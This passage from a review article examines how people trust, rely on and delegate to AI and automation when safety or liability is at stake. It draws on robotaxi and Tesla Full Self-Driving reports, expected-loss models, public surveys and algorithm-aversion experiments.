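# Trust in autonomous systems when life or personal liability is at stake, compared with everyday AI use

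## What trusting a machine means, and what can be at stake

Researchers on trust in automation study when people let machines act or decide for them, and whether they are right to do so. The field developed around factory controllers, autopilots and military systems, and now also covers chatbots, diagnostic software and self-driving cars. Much of the public's use of artificial intelligence (AI) is for everyday tasks, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but a mistake by an autopilot can kill, and one in a legal filing can end a career. Experiments are a better guide than intuition to how far people adjust their behaviour to this difference in stakes, and whether they do so sensibly.

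A chatbot's recipe for lentil soup may include too much salt. The cook can read the recipe before starting, taste the soup while cooking and throw it out if it's bad, so the worst likely outcome is a late dinner.

Some passengers fall asleep in self-driving cars. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles interior designer, dozed off in a driverless Waymo taxi and woke to find firefighters opening the door. The six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour earlier, and a remote assistant had failed to wake him through the speakers. Emergency services in Austin, Texas, recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. That count excludes passengers who woke up on arrival.

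Some Tesla owners sleep while the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but it is only a "Level 2" driver-assistance system, and the driver remains responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, in which Tesla owners slept or stopped paying attention while the car drove. It also found 13 citations issued to California drivers. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners who fool the car's cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the system runs told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The videos show that some people trust the system with their lives even though its maker tells them not to, but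 they don't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many drivers sleep without being filmed.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a letter asking regulators to ensure that nothing encourages "dangerous levels of reliance". "Reliance" is the right word because a video shows a driver's behavior but not the driver's beliefs.

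### Trust, reliance and delegation

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Many later researchers use this definition. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that if there is no uncertainty about a system's performance, or no risk tied to it, certainty and control replace trust. Someone following a chatbot's recipe is uncertain but hardly vulnerable, so their reported trust in the chatbot reveals very little about how they would behave in an automated car.

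Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires a partner capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) grants that this may be correct as philosophy but replies that people talk and act otherwise, which is enough reason to keep the word when trying to predict behaviour. In one study it cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon".

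Reliance is behaviour, such as using a system, following its advice, or leaving its output unchecked. Researchers measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching them. Lee and See describe a sequence from beliefs about the machine to trust, which is an attitude, then to an intention to rely on it, and finally to reliance itself. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up would take more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues include risk and stakes among the factors that intervene between attitude and behaviour, so knowing how much people say they trust a system is not enough to predict what they will do when the stakes are high.

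Delegation goes further than taking advice, because a person hands over a task or decision and the system acts without anyone approving each step. The passenger asleep in the back has delegated the whole drive. The cook is only taking advice and can still swap the lentils for beans.

People can rely on a machine they don't trust, as one participant did in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 20 professionals at a large technology company had half an hour and an AI agent to complete a data-science exercise that the company had used in hiring. The participant, a designer with almost no background in data science, had the lowest score on trust in delegating to AI. She handed the work to the agent anyway and finished 63% of it, rating her confidence in the result at 1 out of 5. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need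 to," she said. Because she was both sceptical of the agent and a heavy user of it, a questionnaire about her trust or a log of her session would each have given an accurate but incomplete picture.

People also misjudge how much they delegate. Ma and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a five-level scale running from an autonomous agent to full human involvement, then coded their behavior on the same scale. Of the 12 novices, seven claimed more involvement than the coders saw, and none claimed less. One of them, who described his work as human-led, sent two prompts in the whole session. The sample is small, and people were rating their usual work rather than this unfamiliar exercise, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. The gap is still a reason to prefer observation to self-description when both are available.

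Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See define it for trust, but the idea also applies to behaviour. They use two older terms for the failures: misuse, when people rely on automation in ways it cannot support, and disuse, when they reject capable automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills refused automatic controllers that could have helped them. Good calibration also has to be specific to the situation. A driver might reasonably rely on a car on an open motorway and take over at a lane closure, but could not work out when to switch from an overall level of trust, even if it was accurate on average.

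Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Algorithm aversion means choosing a person over a machine despite knowing that the machine performs better. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classes automation bias as misuse and algorithm aversion as disuse, though it uses "algorithm aversion" more loosely, for scepticism about algorithms in general. The stricter sense is more useful here because avoiding a bad machine is not a mistake.

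Telling bias from good judgement requires knowing when the machine was right. Someone who accepts all of a system's advice will look well calibrated if the system happens to be correct that day. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore count over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Their search of the literature since 2018 found 729 results, of which 22 met their criteria, which included an objective measure of this kind. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants, so they offer little support for conclusions about surgeons, pilots or lawyers, who know their field and could lose their licences.

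### Four kinds of stakes

"High stakes" covers losses that fall on different people. A passenger in a driverless taxi risks physical harm but, as long as they only ride, has no driving duty to neglect. A Tesla owner asleep at the wheel takes the same physical risk and also a legal one. The owner is legally the driver, as Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, stresses, and sleeping at the wheel is illegal in every US state. A doctor or an accountant often faces only the legal risk. If the software errs, the patient or client suffers the harm, and the professional faces the lawsuit or the licensing board. Most people deciding whether to trust a machine also care about harm to others, even when no court will hear of it. The remaining stake is inconvenience, such as a taxi ride that ends with firefighters at the door, a spoiled soup, or lost time.

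A crash near Fairfield, California, in October 2026 combined the first three. A Tesla drove past flares and cones at a closed stretch of motorway and into the back of a parked patrol car. The 22-year-old driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. He had minor injuries. Two officers in the patrol car were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital, while two others ran clear. The California Highway Patrol opened an investigation. Reports differ on whether the feature was active at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers*, so the crash is poor evidence about the software. It does show that other people can be hurt worse than the driver.

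Laboratory experiments can reproduce only some of these stakes. Kohn and colleagues list the ways researchers have made participants vulnerable: a performance bonus for running a simulated pasteurising plant, a decision aid with a patient's health at risk, and a convoy route with the danger of a simulated attack. The bonuses are real but usually small, and a simulated attack injures nobody. When an experiment finds that stakes made no difference, the kind of stake it used is therefore as important as the result.

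### A simple model of expected loss

If an error would cause the same loss whether a machine or a person made it, higher stakes should not change which of them to trust. Let p_M be the chance that the machine errs, p_H the chance that the person errs, and L the loss from an error. The expected loss is p_M × L with the machine and p_H × L with the person, so the better choice is whichever has the lower error rate, however large L is. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine errs 2% of the time and the person 3%. The machine is then the better choice for both trivial and dangerous tasks, and the more someone dreads the loss, the more reason they have to choose the machine, because it makes that loss less likely.

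Checking works differently. Suppose that a check costs c and catches a share d of the machine's errors in time to prevent the loss. It saves d × p_M × L on average, and pays for itself when

d × p_M × L > c.

With p_M = 2%, d = 0.5 and c = 1 euro, the saving is one cent for every euro at risk, so checking pays once L exceeds 100 euros.

| Loss from an error (L) | Expected loss, machine (2%) | Expected loss, person (3%) | Expected saving from a €1 check of the machine |
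|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0.20 | €0.30 | €0.10 |
| €100 | €2 | €3 | €1 |
| €1,000 | €20 | €30 | €10 |
| €100,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 |

Higher stakes should therefore make people check more, but should not change whether they choose a machine or a person. On this model, someone who happily uses a machine for small things but switches to a less accurate person for large ones should instead keep using the machine and check it more.

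The argument assumes that a check works equally well on the colleague and the machine, and it can fail when that is not true. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the colleague's errors, because the colleague can explain each step, but only half of the machine's. Checking then lowers the colleague's error rate from 3% to 0.6% and the machine's from 2% to 1%. The machine is better for small losses, where nobody would bother to check, but the colleague is better once L passes about 71 euros. Preferring people at high stakes can therefore be rational, provided that someone actually checks their work. This reasoning does not apply to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, because the passenger checks neither.

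Under the checking rule, checking becomes worth less as machines improve and p_M falls. If one drive in a million would end in a crash costing 5 million euros, and an attentive driver would prevent half of these crashes, attention is worth 2.50 euros per drive, and a tired driver might well prefer to nap. If only a fifth of the loss would fall on the driver, attention is worth just 50 cents to the driver, and other road users carry the rest of the risk. But the driver has to know the error rate to apply the rule. At one crash in ten thousand drives, the same attention is worth 250 euros, and a driver cannot tell the two rates apart from a few hundred uneventful trips.

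So far the decider has cared about harm. Many deciders, such as a hospital manager choosing a diagnostic system, will not suffer the harm and may worry mostly about blame. Let B_M be the blame that falls on the decider after a machine's error and B_H the blame after a person's. A decider who bears only blame chooses the machine when

p_M × B_M < p_H × B_H.

If p_M = 1%, p_H = 2%, and a machine's error brings three times the blame of a person's, expected blame is 0.03 × B_H with the machine and 0.02 × B_H with the person. The manager therefore keeps the person, although the machine would halve the harm. The distortion can also favor the machine. If saying "the system recommended it" halved the blame, the manager would choose a machine even if it erred almost twice as often as the person.

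The result changes if the decider also bears a share of the harm, S. The machine is then the better choice for the decider when p_M × (B_M + S) is smaller than p_H × (B_H + S), which with the same figures means that S must be larger than B_H. A patient deciding about their own treatment has a large S and little blame to fear, and so should choose the machine. The manager, who decides for the patient and has an S of zero, should refuse it.

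Severity alone does not change the manager's decision either. If blame grows in proportion to the harm, L cancels again. A manager who would use the machine for minor cases but refuse it for grave ones must expect the ratio of B_M to B_H to rise with severity, past 2 in this example.

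## What people say they would hand over to AI, and what they do hand over

In surveys, people are generally more willing to give AI a minor task than a serious one, though the gap depends considerably on how the question is worded. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 30,994 adult internet users in 35 countries, conducted in July and August 2023. Respondents rated four statements on a four-point scale, and the researchers counted those who agreed "somewhat" or "strongly" as willing.

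| Role for the AI | Wording | Willing (average of countries) | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Would use an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8%, 89.2% |
| Mental health adviser | Would use a service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0%, 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9%, 77.4% |
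| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6%, 71.3% |

The companion came first and the doctor last, but the wording makes it hard to attribute that order to stakes alone. The "companion" helps with daily tasks, so it sounds more like a calendar app than a friend. The mental health challenge is "minor", while the doctor might be diagnosing anything from hay fever to cancer. Respondents would also "use" the companion and the chatbot, but "let" the teacher and the doctor act on them or their child. To isolate the effect of stakes, a survey would have to ask about a mild rash and a suspected tumour in otherwise identical words.

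None of the statements mentions a human alternative either. Someone who would accept an AI diagnosis may have had a second opinion in mind, or may live far from any doctor, so the 45.3% figure doesn't measure how many people would choose AI over a doctor.

People who were willing to delegate one role to AI tended to be willing to delegate the others, which suggests that the answers partly reflect a general openness to AI. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness. Yankouskaya and colleagues estimate that 30.4% of people with low trust (one standard deviation below the average) would accept the AI doctor, compared with 54.5% of people with high trust. The figures for the companion are 82.0% and 90.8%, a smaller rise partly because most people with low trust already accepted it. This result needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about which end of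 its trust scale means high trust. Women were less willing than men to delegate every role, by 14.5 percentage points for the doctor and 4.3 for the companion.

A much smaller survey covers more kinds of task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI before, and more than half used chatbots or similar tools at least daily. Respondents each read nine short scenarios, each from a different area of life. For each one, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

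The averages only partly fit the idea that people hold back when errors are serious. Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) averaged higher than medicine and physical health (1.95) and mental health and emotional support (1.51). But creative work, where a bad result rarely hurts anyone, averaged 1.93, slightly below medicine, and personal finance (2.07) was about level with running a household (2.09). Answers on finance were also split, with 18.7% "none" and 17.0% "the entire amount". Each area mixed routine tasks with more serious ones, and the survey averaged fewer than 60 answers per task, too few to compare individual tasks.

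Respondents also rated how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. These ratings were the survey's closest measure of stakes, but neither predicted how much automation people wanted after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Trust in the AI did predict it, with each extra point of trust on a five-point scale associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Stakes may still matter. If people trust an AI less because a task is serious, adjusting for trust removes that effect of stakes on desired automation. The survey also asked people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, which removed much of the danger.

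Mental health ranked second of four in the international survey and last of nine in the American one, but the two results are fairly similar. In the American survey, 31.8% of answers on mental health were "none", while the other 68.2% wanted at least a little help from an AI. In the international survey, 60.6% would talk through a minor problem with a chatbot. It seems that many people would accept some help from AI with their mental health, but few would hand it over entirely.

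When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, they asked it to assist or advise in 66.2% of usable answers, to do the task itself in 48.0%, and to do both in about a quarter. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review or the final say for the person, which is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that people often want to retain authority.

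### What people say about driverless vehicles

Most people say they are reluctant to trust a driverless vehicle with their physical safety. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) covers roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries, surveyed by research institutes between late 2022 and early 2026. When asked "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?", 57% chose 3 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10. About half did the same for a medical operation by a robot.

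An operation is surely more dangerous than a car ride, so discomfort must depend on more than the stakes. Perhaps people picture a surgeon controlling the robot. They may also reason that they would only have an operation if they needed one, but that they have many other ways to cross town.

Bautista and colleagues attribute only 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes to nationality. Yankouskaya and colleagues found a gap of nearly 30 points between the most and least willing countries, even after adjusting for differences between individuals. Both findings can be true, because countries at the extremes can be far apart while people within each country differ even more.

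Americans are warier than the international average. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Of these, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable.

Britons were the most wary of driverless cars in an eight-country comparison by the polling company YouGov in November 2026. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* reports that 73% of Britons are uneasy about them. Press accounts differ on what made them uneasy. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, writes of discomfort with riding in one, and adds that Britons fear job losses most. Agent009 (2026), in *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World In Detesting*, a short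 post about the same article, writes of discomfort with driverless cars "being allowed on UK roads". Someone who worries about taxi drivers' jobs may object to the cars and still think them safe, so the 73% doesn't measure how many Britons think the cars are unsafe. Most of the other countries, which included France, Germany and the United States, also leaned towards discomfort. Singapore was the exception, with 43% positive.

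In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults online whether they would choose a taxi with a human driver or a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. The human driver was the choice of 85%, and the driverless taxi of 6%. In addition, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances.

Some of this reluctance is specific to cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, though they tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven ones some day. Yet YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology for buses, trains* found that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Trains can also kill their passengers, but they run on rails, and automated trains have carried Londoners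 for decades.

Between February and May 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* reports that 9% of residents rated driverless cars "safe" or "very safe" from accidents and injuries, and 12% gave those ratings to Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers. The difference was not statistically significant.

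More respondents rated driverless cars safe from harassment or crime (23%) than cars with drivers (17%). Women accounted for almost the whole gap, with 21% rating driverless cars safe and 13% rating cars with drivers safe. For some passengers the driver is one of the risks, and researchers will miss this if they ask only about the machine.

### How many people ride

The USC researchers also asked residents how they had gotten around Los Angeles in the past year. About 5% had used a driverless ride service, and about 28% had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. That 28% is more than twice the share who considered such rides safe from accidents, so people do take rides they don't consider safe.

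National surveys have found that similar shares of adults have taken a driverless ride. Pew found that 5% of US adults had. Batur and Pendyala, transport researchers at Arizona State University, found that about 7% had, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulators' data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier. Across all its cities, Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. In November 2026 a spokesperson still said "over half a million", so it is unclear how much the weekly total has grown since spring.

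However, a small group of enthusiasts could account for most of the 357,000 weekly rides, because a commuter who takes ten trips a week adds ten to the total. California has about 39 million residents, so the total is about nine rides a week for every thousand people.

Ride counts also change for reasons unrelated to trust. Weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to around 288,000 in July and August, then jumped in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in freeway service, which Waymo began to lift at the end of July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state imposed the ban in November after Waymo's cars had driven into work zones, and that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. If ridership falls this winter, the ban may explain the drop better than a loss of trust among passengers.

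Availability matters even more when we compare ridership with the surveys. Waymo was open to the public in only 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Even in Los Angeles, it covers a smaller area than the ordinary ride-hailing apps, according to the local news outlet LAist. The 5% and the 28% therefore do not come from people choosing between equally convenient cars.

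A little arithmetic shows how much this can distort the picture. Let a be the share of adults who have had a realistic chance to ride, and w the share who would take that chance. Then

share who have ridden = a × w.

In Pew's survey, 23% of adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car, and 5% had ridden in one. If those 23% are the people willing to ride, and a fifth of all adults have had the chance, about 4.6% should have ridden, so there would be no gap to explain between what people say and what they do. But if only a tenth of adults have had the chance, half of them took it, more than twice the 23% expected from the survey answers. Without a good estimate of how many adults have had the chance, the low national ridership of 5% is not evidence of either deep distrust or hidden enthusiasm.

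The calculation also depends on people in cities with robotaxis thinking like people elsewhere, and they probably don't. About 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents in other cities, according to the car news site InsideEVs. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured parents in the service areas, or Waymo may have opened in places where people were already keener on robotaxis.

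In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. The ride itself may have reassured some of them, but people who were already at ease are also more likely to book one. The other 60% of riders did not say they would be that comfortable. They may have ridden out of curiosity, because a friend had the app or because the wait was short.

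Most people who answer these surveys have never ridden in a driverless taxi. They may be picturing a crash they saw on the news, whereas someone booking a ride is looking at the price and waiting time. They may also imagine being entirely alone with a machine, although Waymo has remote staff who help its cars about four times per hundred rides in California. Survey respondents can also refuse a driverless taxi "under any circumstances" without having to find another way home.

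### Serious questions to chatbots

Far more people use chatbots than robotaxis, but the stakes of chatbot use are harder to see from the outside. More than 70% of ChatGPT conversations are unrelated to work, according to a usage analysis that Wheeler and colleagues cite, and most of those involve practical guidance, information or help with writing. These categories can include both low-stakes and high-stakes requests. Practical guidance could mean how to season lentils or how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and help with writing could mean a birthday card or a reply to a landlord who is threatening eviction. The 70% figure alone does not show what share of conversations concerns health, law or money, or how many users acted on the answers.

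Asking a chatbot a medical question can be more dangerous than riding in a driverless taxi. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles, so if the cars collide as often with passengers as without, about one ride in 39,000 involves a collision, which may be no worse than a scraped bumper. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot wrongly told one in a thousand people with chest pain to wait until morning. That error would be about 39 times as likely as a collision on an average ride, and far more likely to kill.

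A user who asks about chest pain can still ring a doctor before acting on the answer, a protection the passenger lacks. This only helps if the user thinks to do it. People with chest pain may well call, because they know it can be serious. Someone who asks about a stiff neck and a headache may blame a bad pillow and not realise they should be asking about meningitis.

The same is true of legal and financial questions. A tenant who asks a chatbot to shorten an email may not know that it deleted the sentence giving the formal notice their lease requires. Users often can't tell how much depends on an answer unless they already know the answer, whereas the danger of riding in a driverless car is obvious to passengers before they set off.

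Surveys are a poor guide to what people ask chatbots. When a pollster asks about being "diagnosed by an AI generated doctor", the wording makes the stakes clear, and more than half of people decline. The same people might later ask a chatbot why their ankle is swollen without thinking of it as a diagnosis, so they could have answered the pollster honestly and still hand over more than they said they would.

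## Whether people choose a machine or a person when an error would be serious

Most of the survey questions did not specify how accurate the machine was or who would do the job otherwise. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) specified both in an experiment reported in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They had 143 students at a German university choose between an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time. Students who chose the expert knew that the algorithm performed better, so their choice was algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

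### Six services with the same odds

Each student played a businessperson who had to decide who would carry out a service they sold. For some, the service was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or evaluating criminal case files, where a failure could harm a customer's health or take away their freedom. For others, it was matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for meal boxes or forecasting the weather, where a failure would usually cause only minor disappointment or discomfort.

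The students answered test questions about the rules, rated how serious their situation was from 0 to 10, and then chose between the algorithm and the expert. A playing card decided whether the service succeeded, so that no one would suspect a computer of rigging the result. The algorithm's pack held seven winning cards and three blanks, and the expert's held six winning cards and four blanks. A winning card paid €4 on top of €2 for taking part, so the expected bonus for every service was €2.80 with the algorithm and €2.40 with the expert.

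In the three grave situations, 36 of 71 students (50.7%) chose the algorithm, compared with 51 of 72 (70.8%) in the three milder ones. If gravity made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 1.4% of the time. Each extra point in the students' own ratings of gravity went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm, though the uncertainty is wide (0.5 to 7.3 points).

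Under the expected-loss model, the seriousness of an error should not have affected the choice, because the algorithm has the lower error rate in every version. Even a cautious student should have chosen the algorithm, since the service could only succeed or fail and the algorithm was more likely to succeed. Filiz and colleagues call the result "the tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most harm.

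However, reading an MRI scan differs from forecasting the weather in much more than how serious an error would be. Forecasters have relied on computers for decades, whereas driverless cars were still a novelty in November 2020, when the experiment took place. Assessing scans and criminal files also requires specialist training, and a mistake with either raises moral questions that a bad recipe doesn't.

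The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing the services in all ten ways of dividing six into two groups of three. Only the division by gravity gave a significant difference, though the division by maturity of the technology came close (p = 0.056). Six services are too few for this check to separate gravity from everything that goes with it, because each of the other nine divisions leaves four of the six grouped as they were for gravity. The students also didn't consider the milder services very mild. They gave recipes an average gravity of 7.87, not far below the 8.68 for criminal files, perhaps because a businessperson who sends out bad recipes loses customers.

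### Changing only the consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, acknowledge this weakness and report a cleaner test. In spring 2024, 150 students at the same university imagined working in management at a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. They could follow an experienced management consultant, who succeeds in 60 out of 100 such decisions, or a specialised computer program, which succeeds in 70. Half of them read that the outcome would barely change the company's profits. The other half read that a wrong decision would cut profits dramatically and might threaten the company's survival. In both versions, students earned €1 if the decision succeeded.

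The share of students who chose the consultant was 17.3% when little was at stake and 30.7% when the company's survival was at stake. The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 27 percentage points. The result suggests that the stakes affected students' choices, but it doesn't establish this.

Filiz and colleagues found a much clearer difference among the 99 business students (p = 0.008). But subtracting those students from the totals shows a difference in the opposite direction among the 51 students from other faculties.

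| Students | Chose the consultant, minor consequences | Chose the consultant, serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| Other faculties | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |
| All | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |

The researchers suggest that business students may find the scenario more realistic. Only 13 of the other students chose the consultant, so the reversal in that group could easily be chance, but it is still a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the business students alone. Even with the company's survival at stake, more than two-thirds of all the students followed the program.

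Nobody in either experiment risked their own safety, job or licence. Choosing the expert cost a student 40 cents on average in the first experiment and 10 cents in the second. With only 10 cents to lose, a student can act as they imagine a responsible manager would, even if they would choose differently with their own company. The reward didn't rise with the stakes, because each student saw only one version and would not have noticed the difference.

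The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a description of high stakes. Someone deciding whether to get into a driverless car might respond more strongly than the students did, or less strongly, like the Tesla owners who sleep at the wheel.

### Studies in which stakes made little difference

Other researchers have varied the stakes and found smaller effects, or none, though few offered a choice between a machine and a person. In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) studied how people react when an algorithm makes a mistake. They varied how much the mistake harmed the person affected, who might, for example, be wrongly denied a job or a loan. According to Filiz and colleagues, the size of the harm did not affect how much participants demanded improvements to the algorithm. But someone can want every faulty algorithm fixed and still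 prefer a person for more serious tasks. Participants also had no financial stake in their answers, and no information that the algorithm was more reliable.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, compared two settings directly. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each watched an AI system classify 14 images. In most conditions, the system made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The researchers varied how severe that mistake was and when it came. Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

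Trust did not differ significantly between the military and social media settings, but it did vary with the severity of the mistake. It averaged 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones, and was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image.

Freel and colleagues found that late, severe mistakes lowered trust significantly only in the military setting. That isn't enough to conclude, as they do, that people are less forgiving of such mistakes there, because the drop could be significant in one setting and not the other even if the true drops were equal. The overall analysis also found no significant interaction between setting and the other factors, although with about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, it could have missed a real difference. The study is weak evidence either way about the setting, and somewhat better evidence that people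 care how bad a mistake is once they have seen it.

Results for financial advice are similarly mixed. In Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 American adults each judged advice on four imaginary money decisions, on topics such as housing, travel insurance or credit card debt. The advice read as if it came from an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, but the recommendation stayed the same. The high-stakes decisions had larger or longer-lasting consequences.

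Stakes did not significantly change how participants' impressions of the advice affected their trust, or how trust affected their willingness to follow it. But participants worried more that high-stakes advice was misleading or could cause financial harm, by 0.44 standard deviations. Their trust was about 0.11 standard deviations lower, and their willingness to follow the advice about 0.16 lower. These drops are small, and they are averages over all three styles of advice. If people grow equally wary of the planner and the AI assistant, they have no new reason to switch from one to the other.

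Labelling a task high-stakes may also affect trust less than whether a mistake can be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five tasks. The researchers considered checking a final assignment before submission the most serious task, yet students trusted the agent about as much there (3.80 out of 5) as when it planned a schedule (3.85). Trust was lowest (3.10) when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing a draft.

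The students could still look at the assignment before handing it in, but they could not take back the email. They also rated the agent's work as less successful on the email (3.70) than on the assignment check (4.80), which may explain part of the drop in trust. Poor work alone is a less convincing explanation for why they wanted the agent to ask first more for the email (4.65) than for the assignment (2.40).

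### What hundreds of studies show about the kind of task

The broadest meta-analysis on this question, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), pools 163 studies with more than 82,000 responses about 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable AI seems at each task compared with people, and how much the task calls for attention to the individual. The researchers predicted that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable and the task doesn't need a personal approach.

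The results fit that prediction. The table below comes from a version of the analysis that splits the tasks at the median of each rating. The figures are differences measured in standard deviations, and a positive figure means people preferred AI.

| | Less need for a personal approach | More need for a personal approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

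Qin and colleagues compared robots with software, behaviour with attitudes, and countries with high and low unemployment, among other things. They did not rate how bad an error would be, so their results can't confirm or refute the Filiz experiments.

People might also turn to a human for serious matters because they want personal attention. They tend to resist AI for medical diagnosis, therapy and job interviews, which are both serious and personal. They tend to favour it for fraud detection, which can involve a great deal of money but is impersonal. If a survey compares diagnosis with route planning, researchers could easily mistake a wish for personal attention for a reaction to danger.

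*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Danger could explain this difference, but so could familiarity with the machines, which also varies between these fields. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones. Both findings are reasons to be careful with the first Filiz experiment, in which students made a hypothetical choice in 2020.

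Some kinds of risk narrow the gap between how competent people think machines and humans are. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) pooled 354 studies of customer service. Customers generally saw machines as less competent than human staff, but the gap was smaller for tasks where the result might fall short of expectations (0.06) than for other tasks (0.17). There was no significant gap for tasks that might embarrass customers or hurt their self-esteem, such as private tutoring. The gap was widest (0.42) where bystanders might see the customer struggle. None of these risks involves injury, so the findings have little bearing on cars or surgery, but they do show that not every kind of risk makes people favour humans over machines.

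### Why people might want a person for serious decisions

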